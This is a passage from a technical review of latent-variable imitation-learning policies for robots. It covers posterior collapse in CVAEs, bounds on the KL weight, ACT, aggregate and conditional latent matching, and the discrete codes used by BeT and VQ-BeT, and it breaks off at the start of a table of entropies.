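Averaged over the demonstrations, this becomes

average KL = I(A; Z | S) + average KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z | s))

The last term is the mismatch between the codes the decoder is trained on and those the prior supplies at deployment, so reducing it is useful. The other term, I(A; Z | S), is the conditional mutual information between action and latent. It measures how much z reveals about the demonstrated action beyond what the observation does, and this includes the mode. Even with no mismatch, a latent that identifies the mode still incurs a penalty of β for every nat it holds.

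Suppose the encoder in the steering example outputs a mean of −0.95 for left turns and +0.95 for right turns, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two groups of codes hardly overlap, so z identifies the mode in more than 99.9% of cases. The penalty is 1.20 nats, of which about 0.69 is information about the mode and 0.51 is mismatch with the bell-shaped prior. Because the decoder now receives the mode through z, the average absolute error falls from about 1 to 0.08. Encoding the mode this way lowers the total loss only if β is below about 0.76.

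A noisier encoder, with means of ±0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, reduces the penalty to 0.51 nats, but its codes overlap and about 9% of them point to the wrong mode. At β = 0.5, its total loss is lower than the accurate encoder's (0.51 versus 0.68). As β rises, training therefore tends to make the codes for different modes overlap before the latent stops encoding the mode entirely.

Posterior collapse is the extreme case of this process, in which the encoder's output no longer depends on the demonstrated action. If that output also equals the prior, the penalty is zero. The decoder then receives pure noise as z and learns to ignore it, which leaves a regression policy that averages the demonstrated actions.

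Posterior collapse is the correct solution when the observation already determines the action, because z has nothing to add. The usual explanation for collapse in other fields fits robot policies poorly. *Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (2020) associates it with powerful decoders, such as recurrent networks, that can model the data without z. But a decoder that returns one chunk for each pair of s and z needs z to represent two modes for the same s. It loses them because encoding the mode in z would add more to the KL penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction loss.

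### How much information the modes require

Datres and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Take an observation with K equally likely modes, and let M be the mode of the demonstrated action. The encoder turns the action into z, the decoder turns z into a new action, and that action belongs to some mode M̂. Information about M can only shrink along this chain, because each step has access only to the result of the one before. Therefore

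I(A; Z | S) ≥ I(M; Z | S) ≥ I(M; M̂ | S)

If the decoder always returns an action in the demonstrated mode, M̂ determines M, so the last quantity equals the entropy of M, which is log K. The KL penalty is never smaller than I(A; Z | S), so it must also be at least log K, which is 0.69 nats for two modes, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen.

Occasional errors lower the requirement. If the decoder misses the demonstrated mode with probability ρ, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty about M can remain. The requirement becomes

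B = log K − h(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1), where h(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This bound holds as long as the error rate ρ is no worse than random guessing. At ρ = 10%, it is 0.37 nats for two modes, 0.95 for four and 2.18 for sixteen.

The bound applies to codes from the encoder. It gives the minimum information z must hold for the decoder to recover the mode in training, and it doesn't guarantee that codes drawn from the prior will work.

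### A ceiling on β

An upper limit on the same quantity follows from comparing the trained policy with a collapsed one. Let C be the reconstruction loss of a policy whose encoder simply outputs the prior. Its KL penalty is zero, so its total loss is C for every value of β. If training finds the best solution, that solution's total loss can't exceed C. The reconstruction loss can't be negative, so

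β × KL ≤ total loss ≤ C, and therefore KL ≤ C / β

A policy that recovers the modes with error rate ρ needs a KL of at least B. Both conditions can hold only if β ≤ C / B.

Datres and colleagues calculated this ceiling for two of their navigation tasks, with a target error rate of 10%. For Circle, which has two modes, the collapsed policy's loss was 0.459, so the ceiling is 0.459 / 0.368 = 1.25. For Sequential, which has four modes, the ceiling is 0.347 / 0.951 = 0.365.

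No optimal solution can meet the target if β is above the ceiling, but a β below it doesn't guarantee that the target is met. The derivation assumes the reconstruction loss can fall to zero, which real policies don't achieve. It also ignores the mismatch with the prior and any details other than the mode that z records, such as how wide a detour the demonstrator took. All of these use up the budget, so the practical limit on β should be lower than C / B, and possibly much lower.

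### The β sweep

Datres and colleagues trained 20 policies on the two tasks with different values of β. The table omits the larger values, up to about 5 on Circle and 1.5 on Sequential, because at all of them the latent was empty and no rollout succeeded.

| Task | β | KL penalty (nats) | Information about the mode (nats) | Wrong mode after encoding and decoding | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
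| Circle (2 modes) | 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.69 | 0% | 76.6% |
| | 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 5.0% | 90.1% |
| | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 30.8% | 17.4% |
| | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 50.2% | 0% |
| Sequential (4 modes) | 0.001 | 6.32 | 1.39 | 0% | 91.8% |
| | 0.01 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 3.9% | 93.8% |
| | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 21.7% | 72.8% |
| | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 74.9% | 0% |

On both tasks, performance went from good to total failure within a narrow range of β. On Sequential, raising β from 0.01 to 0.04 was enough to cause this. The collapsed policies had error rates of 50% and 75%, which are the rates expected from guessing at random between two and four modes, respectively.

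The ceilings were valid upper bounds on β, but they were far too high. The largest β that met the 10% target was 8% of the ceiling on Circle and 3% on Sequential. The reconstruction losses explain much of the gap. On Sequential, knowing the mode reduced the reconstruction loss only from 0.347 to 0.307, whereas the ceiling allows for a reduction to zero. A reduction of 0.04 outweighs a 1.44-nat penalty, weighted by β, only if β is below about 0.028.

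The same arithmetic shows that the collapse at β = 0.04 wasn't a failure of training. At that weight, the solution that kept the modes at β = 0.01 would have a total loss of 0.307 + 0.04 × 1.44 = 0.365, which is higher than the collapsed policy's 0.347.

No single value of β is safe for every task. At β = 0.1, the policy succeeded in 90% of rollouts on Circle and in none on Sequential. Very small values can also reduce success. On Circle, success was 20 points lower at β = 0.001 than at 0.01, although the latent identified the mode perfectly. This is probably because the encoder's codes had drifted away from the prior, so many of the codes drawn from it at deployment fell where the decoder had little training.

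These thresholds are approximate because each β had only one training run. The result for Circle at 0.31 was also unstable. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 21 points over the last five checkpoints, which was more than the average success rate.

### A rule for choosing β

Because the ceiling is so loose, Datres and colleagues suggest a more practical estimate, which takes two extra training runs. One run trains a collapsed policy on purpose to measure C. The other uses a low β at which the latent clearly keeps the modes, and it supplies a reconstruction loss R and a KL penalty D. That solution beats collapse as long as R + βD < C, which gives a break-even point of

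β* = (C − R) / D

The recommended β is half the break-even point, β*. For Circle, the run at β = 0.1 had R = 0.292 and D = 0.667, so β* is (0.459 − 0.292) / 0.667 = 0.25 and the recommended β is 0.125. For Sequential, the run at β = 0.01 had R = 0.307 and D = 1.437, so β* is 0.028 and the recommended β is 0.014.

The safety margin is needed because training can blur the modes well before full collapse becomes the better option. On Sequential, 22% of reconstructions were already in the wrong mode at β = 0.02, which is below the break-even point.

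Both recommendations fall between a tested value that met the 10% target and one that missed it, so the sweep is consistent with the rule. But this is a weak test, because the sweep didn't include the recommended values and the calibration runs used the highest β values known to work. Calibrating from β = 0.001 instead would give 0.037 for Circle and 0.007 for Sequential. These should also be safe, but the difference shows that the rule gives a rough range.

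An easier check is to watch the KL penalty during training. If it settles below B, the policy can't reach the target error rate, regardless of its loss, and β should be lowered. For unlabelled robot data, this check requires an estimate of the number of modes. A high KL doesn't prove that z encodes the mode, because z may hold other details of the action.

### ACT and its β of 10

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), the best-known CVAE policy in robotics, together with a cheap two-armed robot. ACT's encoder receives the current joint positions and the next 100 demonstrated actions, each with 14 numbers, and outputs a distribution for z, called the style variable. It doesn't receive the camera images, because leaving them out speeds up training. The decoder receives four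 camera images, the joint positions and z, and predicts all 100 actions at once. The KL weight is 10.

That is 8 times the ceiling for Circle and 27 times the ceiling for Sequential. Datres and colleagues conclude that ACT's default is likely to produce single-mode policies. However, β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reconstruction loss, and the two papers may not use the same scale.

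How heavy a penalty β = 10 is in ACT depends on whether the reconstruction loss averages or sums the error over the 1,400 numbers in a chunk. If it averages them, the penalty is very heavy. If it sums them, dividing the whole loss by 1,400 gives an equivalent weight of 0.007, below the 0.01 at which Sequential kept its four modes.

Zhao and colleagues' paper doesn't make it fully clear whether ACT's reconstruction loss averages the errors or adds them up. Its pseudocode lists mean squared error, which is an average, but according to its text ACT uses absolute error, and the text doesn't specify how the errors are combined. Later versions of the software also suggest an average. PyTorch's *ACTLoss*, an implementation in a widely used machine-learning library, keeps the default β of 10 and takes the mean by default. D-Robotics' *backup wip*, a copy of code from the LeRobot robot-learning library,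 adds up the KL penalty over all the numbers in z and averages it only over the training examples. The penalty therefore keeps its full size, while averaging probably shrinks the reconstruction loss.

The navigation study almost certainly averages its loss as well. Each chunk contains 120 numbers, scaled from −1 to 1. If the collapsed policy's loss of 0.459 on Circle were a sum, the average error per number would be 0.004, far too small for a policy that merges two routes around an obstacle.

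If ACT averages, its latent can carry very little information. A published ACT configuration on Hugging Face scales the actions by their mean and standard deviation. A policy that always predicts the mean then has an average error of at most 1, whether absolute or squared, so C is at most 1. With β = 10, the KL term of an optimal policy is at most 1 / 10 = 0.1 nats, while separating two modes with 90% accuracy requires 0.37 nats.

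This limit is an average over all observations, so the latent could carry no information at most of them and more at a few forks. But storing 0.37 nats at a fork adds 3.7 to the loss there. This lowers the total loss only if knowing the mode reduces the average error across the whole chunk by more than 3.7 standard deviations, which is implausible for most robot tasks. Datres and colleagues are therefore probably right about ACT, although their sweep stopped at a β of about 5 and they didn't measure ACT's latent.

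### What ACT's latent does at run time

ACT would follow one mode per observation even with an informative latent, because Zhao and colleagues set z to zero, the prior's mean, in every rollout instead of sampling it. The same observation therefore always gives the same chunk. They chose this partly because a deterministic policy is easier to evaluate. At deployment, ACT is thus a regression policy with a further step that averages overlapping chunks. If its rollouts take different routes, the cause must be small differences in the camera images and joint readings.

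Whether z = 0 gives a valid action depends on where training places the modes. With two equally common modes, the codes in the steering example centre on −0.95 and +0.95. Zero is midway between them, more than three standard deviations from either, where the decoder has had hardly any training and may well output something in the middle. If 80% of the demonstrators turn left, the prior pulls the common mode towards zero. The centres would then be at about −0.5 and +1.9, and z = 0 would decode to a normal left turn. Fixing z at 0 can therefore make the policy drop the rarer mode instead of averaging the two, but only if one mode is clearly more common than the other.

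ACT still performed well with the fixed latent. With 50 demonstrations per task, it fitted a battery into a remote control in 96% of 25 attempts and opened a sliding plastic bag in 88%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained ACT without the encoder, the latent or the KL penalty, so the network predicted a chunk from the observation alone. They compared the two versions on two simulated tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket in mid-air. Each task had two sets of 50 demonstrations, one from a scripted controller and one from a person.

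With the scripted demonstrations, removing the CVAE made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. The script always acts the same way in the same situation, so z has no variation to encode. With the human demonstrations, removing the CVAE reduced the success rate from 35.3% to 2%.

The second result is hard to explain if z held no information during training, because ACT with and without the CVAE should then be nearly the same regression policy. Perhaps z encoded some of the differences between the human demonstrations. The decoder could then learn a consistent movement for each value of z instead of a compromise between all the movements, and z = 0 would select a typical one. This would require either that the loss sums the errors after all, or that training stopped at a solution where z holds more information than it would at the optimum.

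Alternatively, the latent may have helped without carrying much information. The random z adds noise to the decoder's input during training, which can reduce overfitting on only 50 demonstrations. This alone seems unlikely to raise success from 2% to 35%, but the experiment can't rule it out, because Zhao and colleagues report neither the size of the KL penalty nor the effect of changing z.

The human data may not have contained separate modes. One person gave all the demonstrations, and the paper's example of variation is the exact position where one gripper hands an object to the other. Those positions probably form a continuous range within a single mode. The ablation is good evidence that CVAE training helped ACT with inconsistent human data, but we can infer little from it about whether the latent preserved modes.

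Two measurements on a trained ACT policy would narrow this down. The KL penalty for each dimension of z shows which dimensions are inactive, as *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) notes for a related method. Decoding the same observation with the encoder's z and then with z = 0 shows how much the decoder relies on z. The second test requires care with older versions of LeRobot's ACT. Before Zouitine (2025) corrected the code in *fix(act): disable VAE during offline inference*, the encoder also ran during tests on recorded data whenever the demonstrated actions were present. The latent could then leak information about those actions, and the measured error could be lower than at deployment.

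### Remedies for posterior collapse

The most common remedy, often called KL annealing, is to start training with β near zero, so that the encoder and decoder can learn a useful code, and then gradually raise β to its final value. *Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* lists this alongside weaker decoders and changes to the loss, and points out that all three were designed for ordinary autoencoders, not conditional ones. In a conditional model, the decoder can also rely on the observation instead of the latent variable.

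Whether a schedule can help depends on why the latent collapsed. On Sequential with a final β of 0.02, the solution that keeps the modes has a lower total loss than collapse (0.336 versus 0.347), so raising β gradually could steer training towards it. With a final β of 0.04, collapse has the lower loss, so a schedule would at best delay it. Only lowering the final β would fix that, and ACT's β of 10 would probably need lowering too.

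The tests on policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, rather than from behaviour cloning. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) compresses a trained policy into a simpler one with a limited set of latent states. Its encoder can collapse by assigning every situation to the same state. To prevent this, the method raises β to 1 during training and adds a bonus for using many states, which shrinks to zero. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) later reported that training with such schedules concentrates on spreading situations over the latent states, at the expense of modelling the environment and copying the policy. These latent states describe situations rather than alternative actions, so the finding is a warning for cloned policies but not direct evidence about them.

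*Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* used a latent that encodes which task the robot faces, and passed it through an extra layer of radial basis functions, each of which responds to one region of the latent space. This gave the policy a richer representation of the task and helped more than enlarging the network did. The layer makes the information in the latent easier to use, but it doesn't reduce the penalty for storing that information.

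Fixing the encoder's standard deviation reduces the added penalty for identifying the mode. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) found that collapse depends on whether the encoder can learn its own variance, in an experiment with linear models and images of handwritten digits. The steering example suggests why. If σ is fixed at 0.3, the encoder incurs a penalty of 0.75 nats whatever it does. Moving the two means to ±0.95 adds only 0.45 nats, so identifying the mode lowers the loss up to a β of about 2, compared with 0.76 when the encoder could avoid the whole penalty by collapsing. However, if the means stay close to zero, the codes no longer fill the prior.

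The most direct remedy is a minimum information allowance, also known as free bits. The loss charges only for the part of the KL penalty above a threshold λ:

L = reconstruction loss + β × max(0, KL − λ)

The lower bound suggests setting λ = log K. For Sequential, that would exempt 1.39 of the 1.44 nats in the solution that kept the modes at β = 0.01. By the same break-even calculation, this solution would beat the collapsed one up to a β of about 0.8, instead of 0.028. The 0.8 figure is calculated from the published losses rather than measured in an experiment.

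However, an allowance doesn't control what the latent encodes. The encoder could use the free 1.39 nats for walking speed or the width of a detour if that reduced the reconstruction loss more than encoding the mode would. A uniform allowance also suits robot data poorly if most observations have one mode and only a few have several, because the encoder then has free capacity even where there is no choice to record.

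## Can the right latent be drawn when there is no demonstrated action to encode?

During a rollout, a CVAE's codes are sampled from the prior. A latent that separates the modes perfectly in training is useless if the decoder never learned to decode most of the codes sampled this way. The Circle policy with β = 0.001 probably had a milder form of this problem.

Datres and colleagues describe the problem in terms of regions of the latent space. For an observation s, let Rₖ(s) be the set of codes that the decoder f turns into an action in mode k:

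Rₖ(s) = {z : f(z, s) is in Cₖ(s)}

The robot follows mode k with the probability that the prior assigns to the region Rₖ(s). Any probability the prior places outside all of these regions is bridge mass. Training can reduce bridge mass by moving the codes toward the prior or the prior toward the codes.

### Matching the whole batch of codes

The ordinary KL penalty compares the encoder's output for each demonstrated action with the entire prior. Aggregate matching instead pools the codes from many demonstrations and compares the pool with the prior, so individual codes can lie anywhere as long as their combined distribution matches the prior.

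Suppose the prior in the steering example is a standard normal distribution, and the encoder spreads the codes for left turns over the negative half of the bell curve and the codes for right turns over the positive half. The KL divergence from either half to the full curve is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so an ordinary CVAE incurs a penalty of 0.69β. The aggregate penalty is zero because the two halves together form the full curve, even though the sign of z always identifies the mode.

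Datres and colleagues prove that this works for any number of modes if their codes don't overlap and the prior equals the weighted mixture of those codes. Keeping the mode information then adds no penalty, so the upper limit on β no longer applies.

However, matching the prior perfectly doesn't guarantee a useful latent. An encoder could put fast turns in the positive half and slow turns in the negative half, whatever their direction. It would match the prior just as well without encoding the mode, and only the reconstruction loss would favour encoding direction instead. The decoder also can't switch abruptly from left to right at z = 0. If it changes gradually between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, 8% of the prior's draws will fall in that range, and many of them will steer the robot towards the obstacle.

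### Maximum mean discrepancy and Sinkhorn divergence

Datres and colleagues tested two versions of aggregate matching. In both, the encoder maps each demonstrated chunk to a single code without adding noise, which would make the ordinary KL penalty infinite. Each training step compares a batch of these codes with the same number of draws from the prior.

One version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a similarity function k:

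k(z, z′) = C / (C + |z − z′|²)

This similarity equals 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The penalty is the average similarity within the encoder's batch, plus the average similarity within the prior's batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two batches. Suppose C = 1, both encoder codes are 0, and the prior's draws are −1 and +1. The penalty is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the encoder moves one code to −1 and the other to +1, the penalty falls to zero, regardless of which demonstration gets which code. The tested version sums the similarities for four values of C to respond to both small and large distances.

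The other version uses Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on how far one batch must move to match the other. It pairs encoder codes with prior draws to minimise the average squared distance between them. In the same example, each code has to move a distance of 1, so this average is about 1 before the move and 0 after it. In practice, each code can be matched partly to several draws, which makes the calculation fast and the gradients smooth. A correction is then subtracted so that identical batches score zero. A code far from the prior has little effect on the MMD penalty, because its similarity to everything else is already close to zero. The Sinkhorn penalty pulls such a code back more strongly, because squared distance keeps growing as the code gets farther away.

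### Priors that depend on the observation

The prior can also adapt to the codes. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026), a re-run of ACT's CVAE ablation, notes that the original CVAE's prior depended on the observation, whereas ACT uses the same normal distribution for every observation. A better prior alone would not help ACT, though. In the re-run, the trained models' reconstruction loss, averaged over the chunk, is about 0.09. With the KL penalty weighted by a β of 10, the latent therefore carries almost no information for a prior to reproduce.

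*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) introduced Play-LMP, an early robot policy with a learned prior. The data came from people with no assigned task, who steered a simulated arm around a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. Each training example is a short window from these recordings, with the last moment of the window as the goal. People can reach the same goal in several ways, so the current state and the goal together don't determine the actions.

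Play-LMP has two networks that output distributions over a latent plan: an encoder (plan recognition), which receives the whole window, and a prior (plan proposal), which receives only the current state and the goal. A KL penalty pulls the two distributions together, and Lynch and colleagues found that weighting it by a β below 1 was enough to prevent posterior collapse. As *PLATO* (2022) explains, the encoder can't run at deployment because it needs the full trajectory. The policy therefore samples a plan from the prior, follows it for 32 steps (about a second), and then samples another. *DreamFormer* (2026) still describes this design as a way to resolve the ambiguity in play data.

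With object positions as input, one Play-LMP policy succeeded in 85.5% of attempts across 18 tasks. Eighteen separate policies, each cloned from 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latent plan. A policy trained on the same play data without a latent is a better comparison, and Play-LMP outperformed it by up to 50 percentage points on individual tasks. Both policies output mixture distributions, so the one without a latent could also represent several actions. Play-LMP's advantage may come from keeping the same plan for a second, while the other policy draws every action separately. Lynch and colleagues didn't count how many ways of reaching a goal either policy used.

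Play-LMP's prior is a single Gaussian, so it has the same problem in latent space that Gaussian policies have in action space. In the steering example, an accurate encoder places its codes around −0.95 and +0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of almost 1, so learning the prior changes almost nothing at this observation. About 27% of its draws fall between the two clusters, more than two of the encoder's standard deviations from either centre. A learned Gaussian helps when the codes for different observations lie in different places, but it can't represent two clusters at one observation.

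*LAFP* (2026), which infers latent actions from changes between observations, notes that a network trained to predict these codes directly with squared error can also merge several modes into one prediction. It instead uses a flow model, which can learn a distribution with several modes.

Datres and colleagues' flow prior works in the same way. In training, the encoder turns a demonstrated chunk into a code z₁, and the computer draws random noise u and a time t between 0 and 1. The flow network receives the observation, t and the intermediate point (1 − t)u + tz₁, and learns to predict the direction z₁ − u. At deployment, the policy starts from fresh noise, follows the predicted directions in ten small steps, and passes the result to the decoder.

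### How often prior codes give a valid path

Datres and colleagues measured the deployment problem directly by decoding latent codes from both sources on their four navigation tasks. They counted a path as valid if it met the tasks' success criteria, whichever route it took. The CVAE had a β of 0.01. The first two columns of figures are averages over all four tasks, and the last two show the gaps for Radial and Corridor, the tasks with 16 modes.

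| Training method | Valid paths from encoder codes | Valid paths from prior codes | Gap, 16 modes | Gap without regularisers, 16 modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE with KL penalty | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MMD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Flow prior | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Aggregate matching gave better codes in training but worse draws at deployment. With MMD, 72% of the encoder's codes led to valid paths, the highest share of the four methods, but only 57% of the prior's draws did. The CVAE's share fell much less between the encoder and the prior, and its prior's draws led to valid paths more often than those of either aggregate method. The flow prior did best at deployment, but was only three points ahead of the CVAE.

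Better sampling would leave most of these failures in place, because 28–35% of the paths were invalid even with codes from the encoder. Drawing codes from the prior instead raised that share by at most about 15 percentage points.

The results also depend on several latent regularisers, which keep the codes easy to sample. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Another regulariser adds a little noise to each code before decoding, so the decoder learns to decode a small neighbourhood around the code instead of a single point. A third penalises codes whose average is far from zero, whose spread differs from the prior's, or whose dimensions are strongly correlated.

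Removing these regularisers raised the average gap over all four tasks from 0.14 to 0.32 for MMD and from 0.12 to 0.32 for Sinkhorn. The increase was larger on the 16-mode tasks. The CVAE hardly changed, probably because its encoder already adds noise and the KL penalty keeps each code close to the prior. On Sequential, paths from the Sinkhorn policy's prior mostly followed the valid branches with the regularisers but scattered widely without them. Datres and colleagues removed all the regularisers together, so the experiment doesn't show which matters most.

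### Matching codes to the right observation

Each navigation task has a fixed layout, but most robot tasks don't, and pooling codes from different observations can then hide a mismatch with the prior. Suppose one observation has only negative codes and another has only positive ones. Together they match the normal prior, so the aggregate penalty is zero. At deployment, a code drawn from that fixed prior has the wrong sign for the observation half the time, and the decoder was not trained on that combination.

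Conditional aggregate matching compares pairs of an observation and a code. In the Sinkhorn version, the cost of matching encoder code i with prior code j is

|zᵢ − zⱼ|² + λ|hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where h is a summary of the observation, scaled to length 1, and λ sets how much the observations count. Matching codes from dissimilar observations therefore costs more. Datres and colleagues used λ = 1, which adds at most 4 to the cost. For comparison, two random draws from a standard normal distribution with 16 dimensions, the size of their latent, have an average squared distance of 32.

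The experiment tested three priors with Sinkhorn matching on Push-T with camera images. The score is the final overlap between the block and its target, from 0 to 1. The other columns give the average error of the decoded chunks compared with the demonstrated ones.

| Prior | Final overlap | Error with encoder codes | Error with prior codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed normal | 0.0004 | 1.98 | 38.9 |
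| Learned | 0.44 | 2.05 | 16.9 |
| Learned, with conditional matching | 0.75 | 2.04 | 20.2 |

All three policies reconstructed the demonstrations about equally well, so the difference in overlap must come from how they draw codes from the prior. An ordinary CVAE with a fixed normal prior did better on the same task, with an overlap of 0.66, because its KL penalty pulls the codes for every observation towards the same distribution. The failure came from combining a fixed prior with a penalty that lets the codes for different observations occupy different parts of the latent space.

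Conditional matching raised the overlap from 0.44 to 0.75, but the average error of the prior's chunks also rose. A few very bad chunks may dominate that average, which would make it a poor guide to performance. The experiment is also a better test of whether codes fit their observation than of whether the prior covers several modes, since Datres and colleagues estimate that Push-T has barely more than one mode per observation.

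These methods can still drop one of two real modes. The tissue-grasping policy that settled on one side used Sinkhorn matching with a learned prior. The MMD version used both sides almost equally, with an entropy of 0.98 bits. It is unclear whether the Sinkhorn policy lost the other side in the encoder or in the prior, because there were only 20 rollouts per policy and no separate test of the encoder's codes.

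### Latent policies from 2025 and 2026

*VFP* (Zhai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares actions instead of codes. Its prior is a diffusion model that depends on the observation, and the code selects one of several flow networks to produce the action. An extra Sinkhorn term in the loss compares the policy's actions with the demonstrated ones and penalises pairs from different observations more heavily. In principle, this addresses the deployment problem directly, because a code that leads to a collision raises the loss wherever it lies in the latent space.

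With a well-chosen weight, the term improved performance by 44% on D3IL and 36% on Kitchen, compared with training without it. The improvement was only about 2% on two benchmarks with less varied demonstrations. On D3IL's obstacle task, the full policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts, compared with 2% for a flow policy without a latent. That gap also includes the effects of the latent and the separate flow networks. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often their prior's codes lead to valid actions, so their results don't show that better prior coverage caused the improvement.

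Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) do measure the distance between codes and priors, in *Latent Diffusion Policy*. They first train a CVAE with a learned prior, then freeze it and train a flow model to generate its codes. On 14 simulated two-arm tasks, they calculated the Fréchet distance from the encoder's codes to the learned prior and to a standard normal distribution. For one-dimensional normal distributions, this distance is

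(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The learned prior was closer on every task, typically by a factor of about six. This supports making the prior depend on the observation, but the measure compares only means and spreads, so it is weak evidence about modes. In the steering example, the measure is practically zero between the two clusters and a standard normal prior, even though 27% of the prior's draws fall between the clusters. The learned prior is also not used at deployment, when the flow model generates the codes.

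Zhou and colleagues report that smaller distances went with higher success on ten single-mode tasks (a correlation of −0.78). Across all 14 tasks, the correlation calculated from their published figures is only about −0.07, or −0.3 without one extreme value. The distance is therefore an unreliable predictor of success, and directly counting valid paths from deployment codes, as in the navigation tasks, is a better test.

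## Do discrete codes, or training without an encoder, keep more modes?

A continuous latent always has values between the code for left and the code for right, and sampling from the prior sometimes produces one. A discrete latent takes its value from a finite list, which leaves out these in-between values. The policy still has to give each mode its own code and turn that code into a valid action.

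### Behavior Transformers

Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, applied this idea to the actions themselves. Before training their policy, BeT, they sorted the dataset's actions into k bins with the k-means algorithm. It starts with k centres, assigns each action to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its actions, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Each demonstrated action then equals the centre of its bin plus a remainder, called the offset.

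A transformer receives the last few observations and outputs a probability and an offset for each bin. During a rollout, the policy samples a bin from these probabilities and adds the bin's offset to its centre.

Suppose the steering example has bins centred on −1, 0 and +1, and the actions in the middle bin were demonstrated on open floor. At the obstacle, half of the demonstrated actions fall in the left bin and half in the right. A classifier's usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct bin. The average loss at the obstacle is lowest when the policy gives half its probability to each outer bin and none to the middle one, because no action demonstrated there falls in the middle bin. A regression policy would choose the middle instead.

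BeT uses a variant called focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p. The extra factor shrinks the loss on bins that the policy predicts confidently, so rare bins count for more. This protects minority modes but distorts the proportions between modes. With γ = 2, a common choice, and demonstrators who go left 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the policy goes left only 63% of the time. An even split stays even, and bins that no demonstrator used at that observation still get no probability.

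### When bins and modes don't match

BeT still averages two modes if they fall in the same bin. It trains each offset with squared error on the actions in its own bin, so the best offset points to their mean. With a single bin, BeT is a regression policy. When Shafiullah and colleagues tested this version, its performance fell to 25% of normal on a block-pushing task and 68% in Kitchen. In 100 Kitchen rollouts, it completed tasks in only one order.

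Adding bins doesn't reliably keep two modes out of the same bin, because k-means fits the bins to the whole dataset rather than to the actions for a single observation. At a narrow fork, the left and right actions might be −0.1 and +0.1. If most actions in the dataset are much larger, both can easily end up in the same bin.

The opposite mismatch, where one mode is spread over several bins, is less harmful because each bin can still lead to a valid action, but it gives the classifier more bins to tell apart with the same data. Shafiullah and colleagues found that adding bins raises the classification loss and lowers the offset error, and they chose 24 bins for block pushing and 64 for Kitchen. The exact placement of the bins seems to matter less than having them at all. On three tasks, evenly spaced bins kept 90–96% of BeT's performance, while a Gaussian-mixture output on the same transformer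 kept 30–86%.

BeT also samples a new bin at every step, so it could start left and then switch to the right. Conditioning on earlier observations helps prevent this. In one toy task, three demonstrated routes cross at the same point, where the route can't be determined from the robot's current position alone. BeT followed the routes better with a short history of observations than without one.

### How closely BeT matched the demonstrators

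In a simulated driving task, the demonstrations passed a block of buildings on the left and right equally often. BeT went left in 34% of 100 rollouts and right in 64%. This split is too uneven to be chance, but BeT kept both modes. The regression policy went right every time it succeeded.

The block-pushing results are weaker evidence, although they look even better. BeT reached the red block first in 54% of rollouts and the green one in 46%, close to the demonstrators' even split. But the blocks start in random positions, so a policy can reach either block first without having two modes at any one observation. Even the regression policy, which is deterministic, reached red first in 41% of rollouts and green first in 25%.

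### VQ-BeT

K-means works poorly on action chunks, which have many dimensions that vary together. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, replaced k-means with a learned set of codes. Their policy, VQ-BeT, trains in two stages.

The first stage uses only actions. An encoder turns an action or chunk into a vector, which is matched to the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of learned vectors. A second codebook then encodes the remainder, or residual, so the method is called residual vector quantisation. In one dimension, suppose the encoder outputs 0.83 and the first codebook contains −1, 0 and 1. The nearest entry is 1, which leaves a remainder of −0.17. If the second codebook contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the nearest entry is −0.2, and the decoder receives the sum, 0.8. The second code thus adds detail to the coarse grouping given by the first. With 8 to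 16 entries in each codebook, VQ-BeT has 64 to 256 combinations.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reproduce the demonstrated action. It also moves each codebook entry and the encoder outputs assigned to it towards each other.

In the second stage, a transformer learns to predict the two codes from the observations, again with focal loss, and adds an offset to the decoded action. Errors on the second code are weighted less than errors on the first, typically a tenth as much. When Lee and colleagues weighted both codes equally or used only one codebook, performance dropped.

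In most of the simulated tasks, VQ-BeT draws the two codes independently, so it can combine codes that never occurred together. Mixture policies with separate components for each dimension have the same problem. In VQ-BeT, this should do little harm if the first code identifies the mode, because the second then makes only a minor correction. Lee and colleagues tried blocking every combination that never appears in the dataset, but this gave no consistent benefit. The filter also can't detect when a combination that is valid at one observation is wrong at another.

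### The reported entropies

Lee and colleagues measured diversity by the order in which a policy completed its subtasks. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot visits four corners in any order. The diversity values for two-way and four-way choices are close to 1 and 2, so the unit must be bits.

| Task | BeT | Diffusion (convolutional) | Diffusion (transformer) | VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
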